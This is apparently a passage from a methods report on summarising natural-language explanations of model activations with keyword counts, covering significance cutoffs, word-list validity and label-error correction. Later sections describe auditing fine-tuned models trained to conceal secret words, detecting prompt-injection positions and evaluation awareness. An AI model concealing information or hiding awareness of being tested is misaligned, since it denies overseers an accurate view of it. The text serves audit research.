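A summary can include both named and searched words if the researcher divides the 5% error rate between the two groups. If half goes to five named words, the cutoff for each is 0.025/5 = 0.005. If the other half goes to 2,000 searched words, the cutoff for each is 0.025/2,000 = 0.0000125. The summary should list the two groups separately so that readers know which cutoff each word met.

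This works only if readers can trust that the words were named before they were tested. Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025) propose, in *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, publicly archiving the search output before anyone opens the held-out data. For a keyword summary, a dated file listing the chosen words, the rules for matching them and the planned test would serve this purpose.

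### How stable a top-20 list is

A word can pass a significance test even if its exact rank is due to chance. To measure how much chance affects the ranking, the researcher resamples whole activations, as in the cluster bootstrap, ranks all the words again and records the top 20. After 1,000 repetitions, each word's inclusion rate is the share of resamples in which it ranked in the top 20.

"Harbour" can't have an inclusion rate above 87%, because 13% of the resamples miss both of its activations. A word whose true rank is close to 20 will be included about half the time, even if the difference behind it is real. A low inclusion rate therefore means the word's place on the list is uncertain, and removing the word altogether may be a mistake. If several synonyms keep replacing one another on the list, their shared theme may be stable even though no single word is.

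Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, illustrate how much word lists can change with the training sample. They trained ten classifiers to tell 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from 800 invented by paid writers. Each classifier used a different 90% of the reviews, and they listed its 25 strongest words for each type. Only 16 words for genuine reviews and 14 for deceptive ones stayed predictive in all ten. Any two classifiers shared eight-ninths of their training texts, so lists from independent samples would probably agree less.

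One of the 14 stable words was "Chicago". Qu and colleagues suggest that writers of fake reviews tend to give a hotel's full name, including the city. The word is a reliable clue in this collection, but fake reviews of hotels in Houston would more likely contain "Houston". Resampling the same collection can't reveal this limit, because every resample contains only reviews of Chicago hotels.

### Presenting the list

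A list that includes five synonyms for one idea will mislead readers. The researcher can combine synonyms, but should choose the groups using the discovery half and apply the same groups to both sets. A group's rate is the share of explanations that mention any of its words. If "ship" appears in 12% of explanations, "boat" in 5% and "vessel" in 4%, the group's rate could be anywhere from 12% to 21%, depending on the overlap. Grouping raises the reference rate too, so adding "vessel" can weaken the contrast if the reference set includes explanations about medicine, where the word is common.

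Each entry needs the rates in both sets and an interval for the difference. For the invented example, the entries could look as follows if each of the two activations for "harbour" produced three mentions.

| Word | Target rate | Reference rate | Difference and 95% interval, in points | Target activations | Reference activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ship" | 12% | 1% | 11 (4.8 to 17.2) | 14 of 50 | 6 of 200 |
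| "harbour" | 3% | 0% | 3 (0 to 7.5) | 2 of 50 | 0 of 200 |

These intervals are valid for words named in advance. For words found by searching, the researcher should take the rates and intervals from the confirmation half.

A word cloud usually shows raw frequency by font size, with no reference rate or interval. It also distorts comparisons between words. If letter height is proportional to a word's rate, a word at 12% is four times as tall as an equally long word at 3% and covers 16 times the area. Longer words also take up more space, so "structured" looks more prominent than "ship" at the same font size. A sorted table or bar chart avoids these problems.

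Readers also differ in how they interpret a summary of many texts. In *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of how people compare many outputs from language models, participants often spoke of diversity or similarity but had no shared definition, and relied on the impression they got from reading. Some needed a handful of outputs to form that impression, and others needed hundreds. One participant wondered whether stories with different plots were similar if they were all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. A keyword list for these stories would have "Joe" and "Fido" at the top and could hide the variety of the plots, so it helps to print a few full explanations next to the list.

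### Summaries written by a language model

A researcher can give all the explanations to a language model and ask what they have in common, instead of counting words. The model can recognize paraphrases and write "advice to take financial risks" where a word count gives "investing" and "bold". But it may not separate background from signal.

This is how format labels misled the judging model in the comparison by Blasi Núñez and colleagues. The judge graded each of four methods five times on each fine-tuned model, with these averages on a scale from 1 to 5:

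| Fine-tuning topic | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | NLA | No access to activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |

The Activation Difference Lens combines several ways of reading the difference between two models' activations. The last column is a baseline in which the judge could only send prompts to the two models. The NLA explanations still helped, since they did better than this baseline on all three topics and better than the activation oracle on medical advice. Comparing them with explanations for other fine-tuned models would probably have helped more.

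A model's summary can also depend on the order of the texts. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, hid ten generated texts among 990 ordinary ones. The ten contained odd combinations, such as baseball rules explained in slang and Croatian text full of emojis. The researchers asked a language model to find unexpected correlations and reshuffled the texts ten times. The model found the planted combinations in some orders and missed them in others, even at temperature 0.

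An alternative is to count features instead of words. A model reads each text, and a sparse autoencoder records which of about 61,500 labeled features are active. Researchers can then compare the share of texts with each feature across sets, as they would compare mention rates, and have a language model summarize the largest differences. A judge checked the summaries by looking for each described property in every text. On average, the properties found by counting features differed more between the sets than those a language model proposed from reading pairs of texts, and finding them cost between a half and an eighth as much. They also tended to be more specific. For example, "asking clarifying questions" is more specific than "flawed reasoning".

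Jiang and colleagues mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, and newer models may be less sensitive to the order of the explanations. It still takes little effort to shuffle the explanations, request several summaries and keep only the points that recur. A recurring point isn't necessarily distinctive, though, because format labels will recur in every summary.

### Testing a proposed difference on new texts

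A description can be tested once someone can decide whether it applies to a given text. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) had the language model GPT-3 read five texts from each of two sets and propose how the sets differ. They collected 60 proposals this way. A second model, the verifier, then compared 400 random pairs of texts, one from each set, to estimate how often the description fitted the text from the target set better. This frequency is the probability of superiority, calculated for a description instead of a word.

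The researchers tested the method on 54 pairs of sets with known descriptions, counting a success when any of the five best proposals had the same or nearly the same meaning as the known description. A smaller GPT-3 model succeeded in 7% of cases on its own and in 31% with the verifier, which they had trained for the task. Training the proposing model as well raised this to 61%, and a larger GPT-3 model with the same training reached 76%. Checking the proposals on more texts than the proposing model could process accounted for about a third of the total gain.

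*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents the follow-up system, D5, which also receives the purpose of the comparison. The researchers tested it on 300 artificial problems, each with one relevant difference and one distracting one, such as a difference in language when the question was about topic. When D5 used GPT-4 as the proposer and had both a stated purpose and a verifier, its top answer was correct 27% of the time. Without the verifier, accuracy fell to 8%.

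For real texts, the researchers split each collection into exploration and validation halves. D5 produced 3,296 descriptions from the exploration halves. Human ratings were expensive, so the researchers selected 21 and paid crowdworkers about $1,500 to judge how well these descriptions fitted texts from the validation halves. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction with a false discovery rate of 10%, 13 remained significant. One was that reviews of Air Canada's low-price airline mentioned a lack of legroom more often than reviews of Air Canada itself.

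For the five descriptions the researchers discuss in detail, the average estimated difference fell from 25 percentage points on the exploration half, where the model made the estimates, to 11 on the validation half, where crowdworkers did. The model's *p*-values were tiny, so sampling error can explain little of this gap. More likely, the model applied the descriptions too generously, and selecting those with high scores favored the ones it misjudged most.

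*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called HypotheSAEs. It first trains a sparse autoencoder to extract features from numerical representations of whole texts. A regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero then selects the features that best predict an outcome, such as a speaker's party. The method uses a language model only in the last step, to describe each selected feature in words.

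The description must match the feature well for the prediction to carry over. Let *S* be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a feature, for an outcome between 0 and 1. Movva and colleagues prove that the description's own difference is at least *S* − δ, where

δ = (1 − the smaller of precision and recall) / (the smaller share of texts without the feature or without the described property)

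Precision is the share of texts fitting the description that also activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that also fit the description. Suppose *S* is 0.30, precision is 90%, recall is 80%, and 95% of texts lack both the feature and the property. Then δ is 0.20/0.95 ≈ 0.21, so the guaranteed difference for the description is only 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09.

HypotheSAEs generated 20 descriptions each for news headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress. Each set of 20 was tested in a single regression on held-out texts, so a description passed only if it added predictive information beyond the other 19. At the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.05/20 = 0.0025, 45 of the 60 descriptions passed, compared with 20 to 24 for three other methods. In a test with five known topics, HypotheSAEs found two exactly, and its other three descriptions were related but too broad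 or too narrow.

Movva and colleagues also compared their method with keywords. An earlier study had identified 300 phrases typical of Republicans or Democrats. These phrases predicted a speaker's party with a score of 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Adding 33 descriptions from HypotheSAEs raised the score to 0.74. The descriptions were also easier to interpret. "Oil companies" was a typical phrase for Democrats, but only the description showed that they were criticizing the companies. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the selection step to account for other known variables, which for explanations could include the type of prompt.

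Testing on held-out texts protects against chance findings, but not against a model that misapplies its own description. Modarressi and colleagues give the example of a model that counts any text with a vehicle as being about cars. If two sets differ in how often they mention boats, the test may correctly find a difference but attribute it to cars. The researchers therefore have a person score the held-out texts without knowing which set each came from. With a keyword count, anyone can verify whether "car" occurs in a text, but the count alone doesn't show what the word refers to.

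## Checking that a word means what it seems to mean

A word-counting program only matches strings of letters, so someone has to interpret every word on a keyword list. Social scientists have used such programs since the 1960s, and some of their findings turned out to depend on a word that didn't mean what they had assumed in the texts they studied.

### One pager and the word "critical"

In November 2009, WikiLeaks published messages sent to American pagers around the attacks of September 11, 2001. The psychologists Mitja Back, Albrecht Küfner and Boris Egloff used them to trace the country's mood through the day. According to the University of Mainz's *Sadness, fear, anger*, the data contained 6.4 million words sent to more than 85,000 pagers. The researchers used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that computes the percentage of a text's words that belong to categories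 such as sadness, anxiety and anger.

Anger words became more frequent all day, while sadness and anxiety words showed no strong trend. *Emotions in pagers after 9/11* quotes the researchers' conclusion that people "steadily became angrier". Time's *Charting the Emotions of 9/11* reports that they also wrote that President Bush's speeches that day had only briefly paused the rise.

In *Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis*, Pury (2011) searched the messages for each of LIWC's anger words and found 16,624 in the 280,074 text messages from the period. Of these, 5,974 (35.9%) came from nearly identical messages to a single pager, each asking someone to reboot a computer and including the word "CRITICAL". LIWC treats "critical" as an anger word because it can mean disparaging, but here it probably meant urgent.

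The timing of these messages made a counting error look like a rise in anger. The first one arrived at 11:42 a.m., and by 3:30 p.m. there were about 46 every five minutes. Their number then stayed level while other traffic declined, so their share kept growing, to about a sixth of all messages. If their share had been constant all day, they would have raised the measured level of anger overall without making it appear to rise over time.

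The correlation between the time and the number of anger words per message was 0.84 with the reboot messages included and 0.20 without them. Even without them, the average doubled after the first attack, from 0.019 to 0.039 anger words per message, but Pury found no clear trend after that. *Dirty*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, says that removing the messages completely eliminates the apparent increase over the day, but it eliminates only the steady climb, not the jump after the first attack.

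In *Automatic or the people?* (2011), the original researchers, Back, Küfner and Egloff, accepted the correction. Miller-McCune's *Sept. 11 Mood Study Based on Texting Is Flawed* quotes them saying the automated messages "did distort our findings for anger" but did not affect the results for sadness and anxiety. They also noted that Pury's analysis still showed a strong increase in anger after the first attack.

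Pury found the problem by chance. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Pury was looking for signs of courage and had opened the messages in a spreadsheet, which shows them line by line, whereas LIWC combines them. The original team had tried to exclude technical material by counting only words that LIWC recognized, but the reboot messages contained ordinary English words, so they passed the filter.

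A stock phrase in sampled explanations can cause the same error. Suppose an explainer often writes "a critical constraint on the next token" when it describes computer code. If the target set contains more code than the reference set, "critical" will become a keyword, and a reader may take it as a sign of hostility or danger. The word count is correct and the sets do differ, but the difference reflects how much code each set contains.

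Stock phrases are harder to catch than the reboot messages. Counting pagers instead of messages would have reduced the 5,974 anger words to one pager out of more than 85,000. But an explainer can use its stock phrase for hundreds of different activations, so the repetition would remain even if we counted activations instead of explanations. Pury recommends reading samples of each key word in context and looking for false positives that repeat. A quick first step is to list the most common phrases around the word, which would reveal if a phrase like "critical constraint on the next" accounts for half of the word's occurrences.

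### Word lists that do not transfer

A word list can misclassify words when researchers apply it to texts from another field. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) tested the negative words in the Harvard dictionary, a widely used list that psychologists and sociologists had developed for general use. They applied it to 50,115 annual reports that US companies had filed between 1994 and 2008. Of the occurrences the list counted as negative, 73.8% came from words that usually have no negative meaning in financial reports.

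Seven words ("tax", "costs", "loss", "capital", "cost", "expense" and "expenses") made up more than a quarter of the total, and only "loss" is typically bad news in a financial report. "Vice" usually referred to a vice president, and "board" to the board of directors.

Counting words like "tax" as negative mostly adds noise and makes real relationships look weaker, because these words appear in nearly every report. "Mine" and "cancer" are a more serious problem because they are common in particular industries. In one mining company's report for 1999, "mine" made up over 25% of the words counted as negative. An apparent link between negative language and stock returns could therefore reflect a difference between mining companies and other companies.

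Loughran and McDonald made their own list by examining every word that occurred in at least 5% of the reports and considering its most likely use there. About half of its 2,337 entries are also in the Harvard dictionary. To test both lists, they sorted the reports into five groups by their share of negative words and compared the companies' stock returns over the four days from the filing date. Returns fell as the share of negative words rose, but only with the new list. The relationship was still weak, with a correlation of −0.021, compared with −0.004 for the Harvard dictionary. When they gave common words less weight, the two lists produced similar results, so much of the Harvard list's weaker performance must have come from a small number of very frequent words.

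Even the specialized list has this problem. It includes "critical", which makes up 0.73% of the negative words in the full reports but 1.63% in the section where managers discuss the company's results. That section often has the standard heading "critical accounting policies", which probably explains much of the difference. The researchers did exclude exhibits, which were another source of repeated text. For example, the standard form a chief executive uses to certify a report contains "untrue", "omit", "weaknesses" and "fraud", whatever the state of the company.

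Explanations cover many fields, so similar shifts in meaning are likely. An explanation of a programming conversation may contain the ordinary technical terms "kill" (stopping a process), "abort" (cancelling an operation) and "injection" (supplying a component with what it needs). A general list of words about violence or attacks would count "kill" and "abort", and perhaps "injection".

An alternative is to learn the word list from an outcome. García, Hu and Rohrer (2022), in *The colour of finance words*, selected words by how stock prices reacted to them, and included two-word phrases to separate different meanings. Their lists predicted price movements in new data better than Loughran and McDonald's did. This method needs an outcome to predict, which most sets of explanations lack. It can also select words that predict well for the wrong reason, as "mine" might in a year when mining stocks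 fall.

### Errors that more data will not remove

LIWC's developers acknowledge that words have several meanings but, according to *Is LIWC reliable, efficient, and effective* (Hunter and Grant, 2025), argue that the resulting errors matter less in large samples. "Mad" counts as an anger word, but someone who is "mad about" a friend will probably use other positive words too, so the overall picture should still be right. Hunter and Grant reply that this is not always true, because audience, genre and topic influence word choice. A large sample averages out errors that are equally likely in either direction, but the errors in the pager data all went in the same direction, so a larger sample would have made the false trend more convincing.

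Hunter and Grant checked LIWC by hand on 2,771 words posted by eight users of a white nationalist forum. For each category they computed precision, the share of counted words that belong in the category, and recall, the share of words belonging in the category that LIWC counted. Of the 280 words LIWC counted as auxiliary verbs, 141 were used in other ways, such as "having" in "having a rebellious attitude", so precision was only 49.6%. All ten words it counted as anger did express anger, so precision was 100%, but it missed another 14, so recall was 41.7%. With only 24 anger words in the sample, the true recall could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. One category also had a misspelled dictionary entry, so LIWC missed every correctly spelled use of that word.

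A keyword with low precision is misleading wherever it appears in a summary, but reading the passages that contain it will reveal the problem. Low recall means that the explanations also express the idea in other words, so estimating recall requires reading explanations that do not contain the keyword.

*When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) examines a more complicated failure, in which word lists had suggested that speakers who expressed more certainty were also more pessimistic. The study attributes this pattern to errors in the lists, which counted negated superlatives as certainty, put words with several meanings in the wrong category, and did not account for words that soften a statement. It recommends testing such a finding on other speakers or subjects, comparing the lists with a context-aware classifier, repeating the comparison with a second, independently trained model, and reading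 individual sentences to find out why the results disagree. Until someone has run these checks, the study advises treating a strong correlation between keywords only as a fact about which words occur together. This advice also suits keyword summaries, because "deception" and "certain" may both be frequent in a target set without any explanation describing a confident lie.

### What validation involves

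Justin Grimmer and Brandon Stewart set out the best-known principles for this kind of research in *Text as Data* (2013). They argue that all quantitative models of language are wrong, though some are useful, and that they can help people read but can't replace careful reading. No method is best for every task, and a method that worked on one collection of texts may fail on another, so researchers have to validate their results each time.

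Validation has to check separately for reliability, which is whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity, which is whether it measures what it is supposed to. Word counts are perfectly reliable because the program gives the same answer on every run, but they can still be invalid. LIWC would have produced the same false rise in Americans' anger however often the researchers ran it.

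When people judge what a word means in context, reliability is no longer guaranteed. The usual check is to have two people code the same texts independently and compute Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for chance:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected if each coder had assigned the same number of codes at random. For the keywords that Dykes and Peters judged, κ was (0.82 − 0.59)/(1 − 0.59) = 0.56. Researchers often consider values above roughly 0.6 or 0.7 good, though any threshold is arbitrary.

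Correcting for chance agreement matters most when a meaning is rare. If two coders each mark 2% of the contexts as about deception but never mark the same ones, they still agree on 96% of the contexts. They would agree on 96.1% by chance alone, so κ is slightly below zero.

High agreement does not establish validity. *How we do things with words* (2019) points out that text analysis often has no objectively correct answer. Without one, a program's accuracy against human codes mainly shows that the program agrees with the coders, which is better evidence of reliability than of validity. Researchers should then look for other evidence, such as agreement with a different method for measuring the same concept (convergent validity) or with something outside the texts, such as opinion polls or later events (predictive validity).

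A convergent check could compare a keyword with the answers of an activation oracle or with a classifier trained on the activations. The two methods should have as little in common as possible. For example, a judge from the same model family as the explainer may interpret a word in the same misleading way. A predictive check compares the word with the model's behavior. If "Russian" appears in the explanations for only some prompts, the model should answer in Russian more often on those prompts. This check can also succeed for the wrong reason, because the word may only mark a type of prompt that produces the behavior.

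Published studies often leave these checks out. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of 421 studies that used automated text analysis on students' evaluations of their teachers, recorded what each study reported:

| Reported in the study | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the data | 410 | 97.4% |
| Evaluation metrics of some kind | 350 | 83.1% |
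| Agreement between annotators | 54 | 12.8% |
| Available code | 43 | 10.2% |
| External validation | 33 | 7.8% |

Most of the metrics measured how well a classifier reproduced existing labels. Several other practices changed markedly between 2015–2018 and 2024–2025, but the share of studies with external validation stayed about the same. Some researchers may have done checks they did not report, so the true figures could be somewhat higher.

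Language models have not solved the problem. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reviews papers that use language models to measure social concepts, and describes their validation as limited and inconsistent. Six of the papers reported no validation for eight tasks in total, five of which produced data for a paper's main analysis. Another paper used a model to label headlines for four concepts but checked only the concept most important to its argument. When researchers did validate, they relied mainly on convergent checks. Someone writing a keyword summary can easily do the same as the headline study, by reading only the most striking word in context and assuming that the other 19 mean what they seem to mean.

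### How an accurate classifier distorts a comparison

A classifier can be right about nearly every text and still give a badly wrong comparison when the concept is rare. Let *p* be the true share of explanations that express the concept, *s* the share of those that the classifier flags, and *f* its false-positive rate, the share of the other explanations that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is then

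measured rate = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose the concept is awareness of being tested, which 1% of the reference explanations express. The classifier finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 3% of the rest, so it is right about 97% of all explanations. But it flags 3.9% of them, and more than three-quarters of those flags are false.

| Set | True rate | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Measured rate |
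|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set | 1% | 3% | 0.9% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| Target set with twice the true rate | 2% | 3% | 1.8% | 2.9% | 4.7% |
| Target set with the same true rate but more false flags | 1% | 6% | 0.9% | 5.9% | 6.8% |

In the second row, the concept is twice as common as in the reference set, but the measured rate is only about 1.2 times as high because false positives hide most of the contrast, as they did for "tax" in the financial reports. In the third row, only the false-positive rate differs from the reference set. This might happen if the target set contains more conversations about evaluating sources or products, which the classifier sometimes misclassifies as tests of the model. The measured rate is 77% higher than in the reference set, although the true rates are equal. With 10,000 explanations in each set, the difference would be more than nine standard errors,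 so a significance test would give an extremely small p-value.

The classifier in the third row is still right 94% of the time, so readers can learn very little from overall accuracy alone about whether the comparison is sound. They need the error rates for each set.

*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) describes the same problem in studies that use automatic labels to estimate how one variable relates to another. It uses a tool that scores the toxicity of online comments to show that even a very accurate classifier can lead to false findings. Its review of empirical studies in communication research found that few researchers acknowledged the problem.

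A keyword search is also a classifier. If it labels every explanation containing "evaluation" as describing a test of the model, its false-positive rate can easily exceed 6%.

### Correcting the labels with a hand-coded sample

If the error rates are known, we can solve the formula for the true rate:

*p* = (measured rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For the third row, this gives (6.84% − 6%)/(90% − 6%) = 1%, the correct value. But the result is very sensitive to *f*. If the researcher uses the reference set's false-positive rate of 3% for the target set, the estimate becomes 4.4%. Correcting with error rates from another study, or from the other set in the comparison, can therefore leave most of the bias in place.

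A safer method is to hand-code a random sample from each set and use it to correct the machine labels directly. Naoki Egami and other social scientists developed this idea in 2023 under the name design-based supervised learning. For explanation *i*, let *m<sub>i</sub>* be the machine's label (1 or 0), *h<sub>i</sub>* the label a human coder would give, and π<sub>*i*</sub> the probability with which the researcher selects the explanation for hand-coding. Let *r<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if it was selected and 0 if not. The corrected label is

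*y<sub>i</sub>* = *m<sub>i</sub>* + (*r<sub>i</sub>*/π<sub>*i*</sub>)(*h<sub>i</sub>* − *m<sub>i</sub>*)

The corrected label *y<sub>i</sub>* is the machine's label if no one coded the explanation. If someone did, it also includes the human label minus the machine's label, scaled up to represent the explanations that no one read. Since *r<sub>i</sub>*/π<sub>*i*</sub> equals 1 on average, *y<sub>i</sub>* equals the human label on average. This holds however inaccurate the machine's labels are, because it depends only on the sampling probabilities, which the researcher chose. The average of the corrected labels can therefore replace the machine's rate in any comparison. A researcher who picks convenient or interesting texts for hand-coding loses this guarantee.

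Suppose the machine flags 684 of 10,000 target explanations, as in the third row of the table. The researcher has coders check a random 500 of the 10,000. The machine had flagged 34 of these 500, and the coders accept 5. The machine's rate in the sample was too high by 29/500, or 5.8 percentage points, so the corrected rate for all 10,000 is 6.84% − 5.8% ≈ 1.0%.

The correction removes the bias but adds noise. Its standard error here is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with about 0.45 using only the 500 human labels. The correction is noisier because most of the machine's positive labels are wrong. Design-based supervised learning reduces this problem by replacing the machine's label with a prediction of the human one. A flagged explanation might then start with a value of 0.13 instead of 1.

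Choosing different explanations to code helps more. If the researcher codes 250 of the 684 flagged explanations and 250 of the 9,316 others, and weights the results by group size, the standard error falls to about 0.24 points for the same amount of reading. If the coders accept 33 of the flagged explanations and none of the others, the estimate is 0.90%. The unflagged sample is still essential, and a single accepted explanation in it would represent about 37 explanations and raise the estimate to 1.27%.

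TeBlunthuis and colleagues also use hand-coded data, but they model the classifier's errors together with the relationship under study and estimate both by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. This can make efficient use of a small hand-coded sample, especially when the machine label is an explanatory variable in a regression. It requires a reasonable model of how the errors arise, including whether they are more common in one set than the other. The design-based correction needs no such model, so it is easier to justify for a simple comparison of two rates.

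### Reading the contexts blind

For a keyword summary, the researcher can apply all this to one word at a time. The procedure needs no software beyond a spreadsheet.

1. Write down the claimed meaning before reading any contexts, for example "the explanation says that the model is, or may be, undergoing a test". Add rules for negated, quoted and hypothetical uses.
2. From each set, draw 50 random explanations that contain the word, or take all of them if there are fewer.
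3. Extract every sentence with the word, together with the sentence before and after it. Remove anything that identifies the set, and shuffle the contexts from both sets together.
4. Have two people independently decide whether each explanation bears the claimed meaning. If it doesn't, they record what the word means there instead, or that it belongs to a stock phrase.
5. Compute κ, settle the disagreements while still blind, and only then reveal which set each context came from.
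6. Publish the share with the claimed meaning for each set, with its interval, and the coded contexts themselves.

Blinding coders to which set each context came from matters because a coder who expects the target set to be about deception will tend to accept doubtful cases from it. Blinding is rarely perfect, since the subject matter can reveal the set. To test it, coders can guess the set for each context, and if they are right much more than half the time, this should be stated in the report.

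Coding both the target and reference explanations is as important as coding them blind. Suppose "evaluation" appears in 600 of 2,000 target explanations and 800 of 8,000 reference explanations, and the researcher wants to report the word as a sign that the model detects it is being tested.

| | Target set | Reference set |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations with "evaluation" | 30% | 10% |
| Sampled contexts with the claimed meaning | 5 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
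| Estimated rate of the claimed meaning | 3% | 3% |
| 95% interval for that rate | 1.0% to 6.5% | 1.8% to 4.5% |

The word is three times as common in the target set, but there is no sign that the claimed meaning is more common there. The last two rows give the word's mention rate multiplied by the share of contexts with the claimed meaning. Their intervals treat the contexts as independent, so they should be wider if many contexts come from the same activation or conversation. They also cover only explanations that contain "evaluation". A claim about the idea itself would require a sample of the explanations without the word, since those might say "benchmark" or "exam" instead.

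Fifty contexts give only a rough estimate, but that is often enough. If the word has the claimed meaning in all 50, the true share is probably above 94%. If it has that meaning in only ten, the claim is clearly wrong for most uses of the word. For a list of 20 words, 50 contexts from each of the two sets make 2,000 in total, which one coder can finish in a little over eight hours at 15 seconds each. When a more precise estimate is necessary, a language model can code the rest, and the human codes serve as the sample for the correction.

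A word that fails this check can stay on the list if its description changes. If 40 of the 50 target contexts for "evaluation" are about weighing the quality of sources, the summary should include that meaning, the count, and two or three of the contexts beside the word.

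## Testing the procedure on cases with known answers

A keyword summary can pass each of these checks and still fail as a whole, for example because a strict cutoff removes the one word that mattered. A researcher can test the whole procedure by running it on a case with a known answer, using the same counting rules, reference set, score and cutoff as in the real study.

### Planted signals, negative controls and interventions

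Researchers can create a known answer by planting a signal, such as a secret word that they train a model to conceal. The share of planted signals that the procedure finds is its recall. In a negative control the signal is absent, so anything the procedure reports there is a false alarm. Estimating either rate takes many cases. A procedure that finds 12 of 12 planted words could still have a true recall of only 78% (0.05<sup>1/12</sup>), and one with no false alarms in 20 negative controls could still have a true false-alarm rate of 14%.

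Some negative controls take almost no work. Torrielli and colleagues tested ways of predicting which token positions would have explanations relevant to an audit. They also shuffled the relevance labels among positions, so that no method could do better than chance. The scores fell to between 0.490 and 0.509, where 0.5 is chance. Someone making a keyword summary can likewise shuffle the target and reference labels, as in a permutation test, and rerun every step, including the final choice of words.

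An intervention tests whether explanations change when the signal does. Blasi Núñez and colleagues combined activations into word analogies, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and the explanations almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The two added words appeared in 27% to 34% and 45% to 78% of explanations, depending on the model, and the answer ("queen") appeared in 80% to 87%. "Man" is closely related to "king", so an explainer that picked up only the general topic would have mentioned both. This is good evidence that the explainer responds to the vector it receives, but it is little evidence of how the model uses such a vector, because the researchers constructed it.

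### Three secret words in the same text

The Taboo organisms combine a planted signal with a negative control, because each model's secret word is absent from the others' training. Torrielli and colleagues used twelve organisms, three for each of four open models. They explained each organism's activations with the NLA for its original model, which had never learned the secrets. The most useful comparison covers the chat formatting and the user's message, where the text is the same for all three copies of a model.

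| Original model | Own word, whole transcript (95% interval) | Own word, shared text | Either of the other two words, shared text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8% (17.0 to 22.7) | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.8% (22.1 to 29.5) | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.8% (22.7 to 31.0) | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.3% (12.0 to 16.7) | 13.5% | 0.3% |

The last column combines two words, so the average rate for a single wrong word is lower. In the whole transcripts for Gemma-3-27B, one of 5,531 explanations contained a wrong word.

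Torrielli and colleagues print three explanations for the same token of the same question, one from each copy of Gemma-3-12B. All three describe a quiz or word puzzle, but one also mentions the "name of the celestial body", another the "opposite of a boat", and the third "snow/ice/weather vocabulary". The puzzle format is background shared by all three copies, and the differences come from the fine-tuning.

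This result answers the text-inversion objection for these models, since the nearby text was the same each time. The secret word could also rarely have been copied from the text, because it occurred in only 3 of 384 transcripts. The explanations didn't depend on hints in the model's reply either. For Llama-3.3-70B, they contained the word at 21% of positions in the user's message and 15% of positions in the reply.

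The intervals in the table come from resampling transcripts, but a test of a claim about fine-tuning in general should use the fine-tuned models as its units, and there are only twelve. In all twelve, the model's own secret word was more frequent than either of the other two. If the three secrets had been assigned at random among the copies of each original model, all twelve would match in only one of 1,296 (6<sup>4</sup>) arrangements. This is strong evidence, though much weaker than a test on thousands of positions would suggest. Recovery also varied with the word, from 10% for "ship" in Llama-3.3-70B to 34% for "snow" in Gemma-3-27B.

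The researchers knew which words to look for, whereas a keyword summary has to pick them out from thousands. With the other fine-tuned copies as the reference set, a word with a rate of 22%, compared with 0.3% in that set, would still almost certainly rank near the top. Plain word matching would also miss few of the relevant explanations, because 88% to 93% of those that a judge considered related to the secret contained the word itself.

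Other planted signals are much harder to find by frequency. In OpenPromptInjection, where the position of the attacker's text is known, 368 explanations across the four models explicitly mentioned an injected or overridden instruction, out of roughly 110,000 positions per model. About 366 of these explanations came from positions inside the attacker's text. Such phrases are excellent evidence when they occur, but a list that requires a mention rate of even 1% would omit them.

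### "Book", "song" and a grid of twenty models

Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran a larger version of the secret-word test, with 20 fine-tuned copies of each original model. They counted every secret word in the explanations for every copy, which gives a grid with 20 rows for the copies and 20 columns for the words. The correct matches are on the diagonal.

Looking down a column separates a real finding from a habit. Let *M<sub>ij</sub>* be the rate at which explanations for model *i* contain the secret word of model *j*. The excess for word *j* is

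*e<sub>j</sub>* = *M<sub>jj</sub>* − (1/19) Σ<sub>*i*≠*j*</sub> *M<sub>ij</sub>*

For most words, the rate was much higher for the model that concealed the word than for the other 19. The exceptions were "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song", which were common for nearly all the models. The background rate of "book" for Qwen2.5-7B was 40%, so a rate of 60% for the "book" model would be an excess of only 20 percentage points, compared with 60 for a word with the same rate and no background.

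The high hit rates for "book" and "song" are therefore weak evidence, and an auditor with only one fine-tuned model could not tell this.

A single column is weak evidence, because a word's own model would have the highest of the 20 rates one time in 20 by chance alone. The evidence for real recovery is that the same pattern appears in most columns.

### Training an NLA to name secrets

When Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained two of the NLAs further, they added a reward for explanations that contained the correct secret word. The six training words included "book" and "song", so these two words could not inflate the result of the final test on seven other models.

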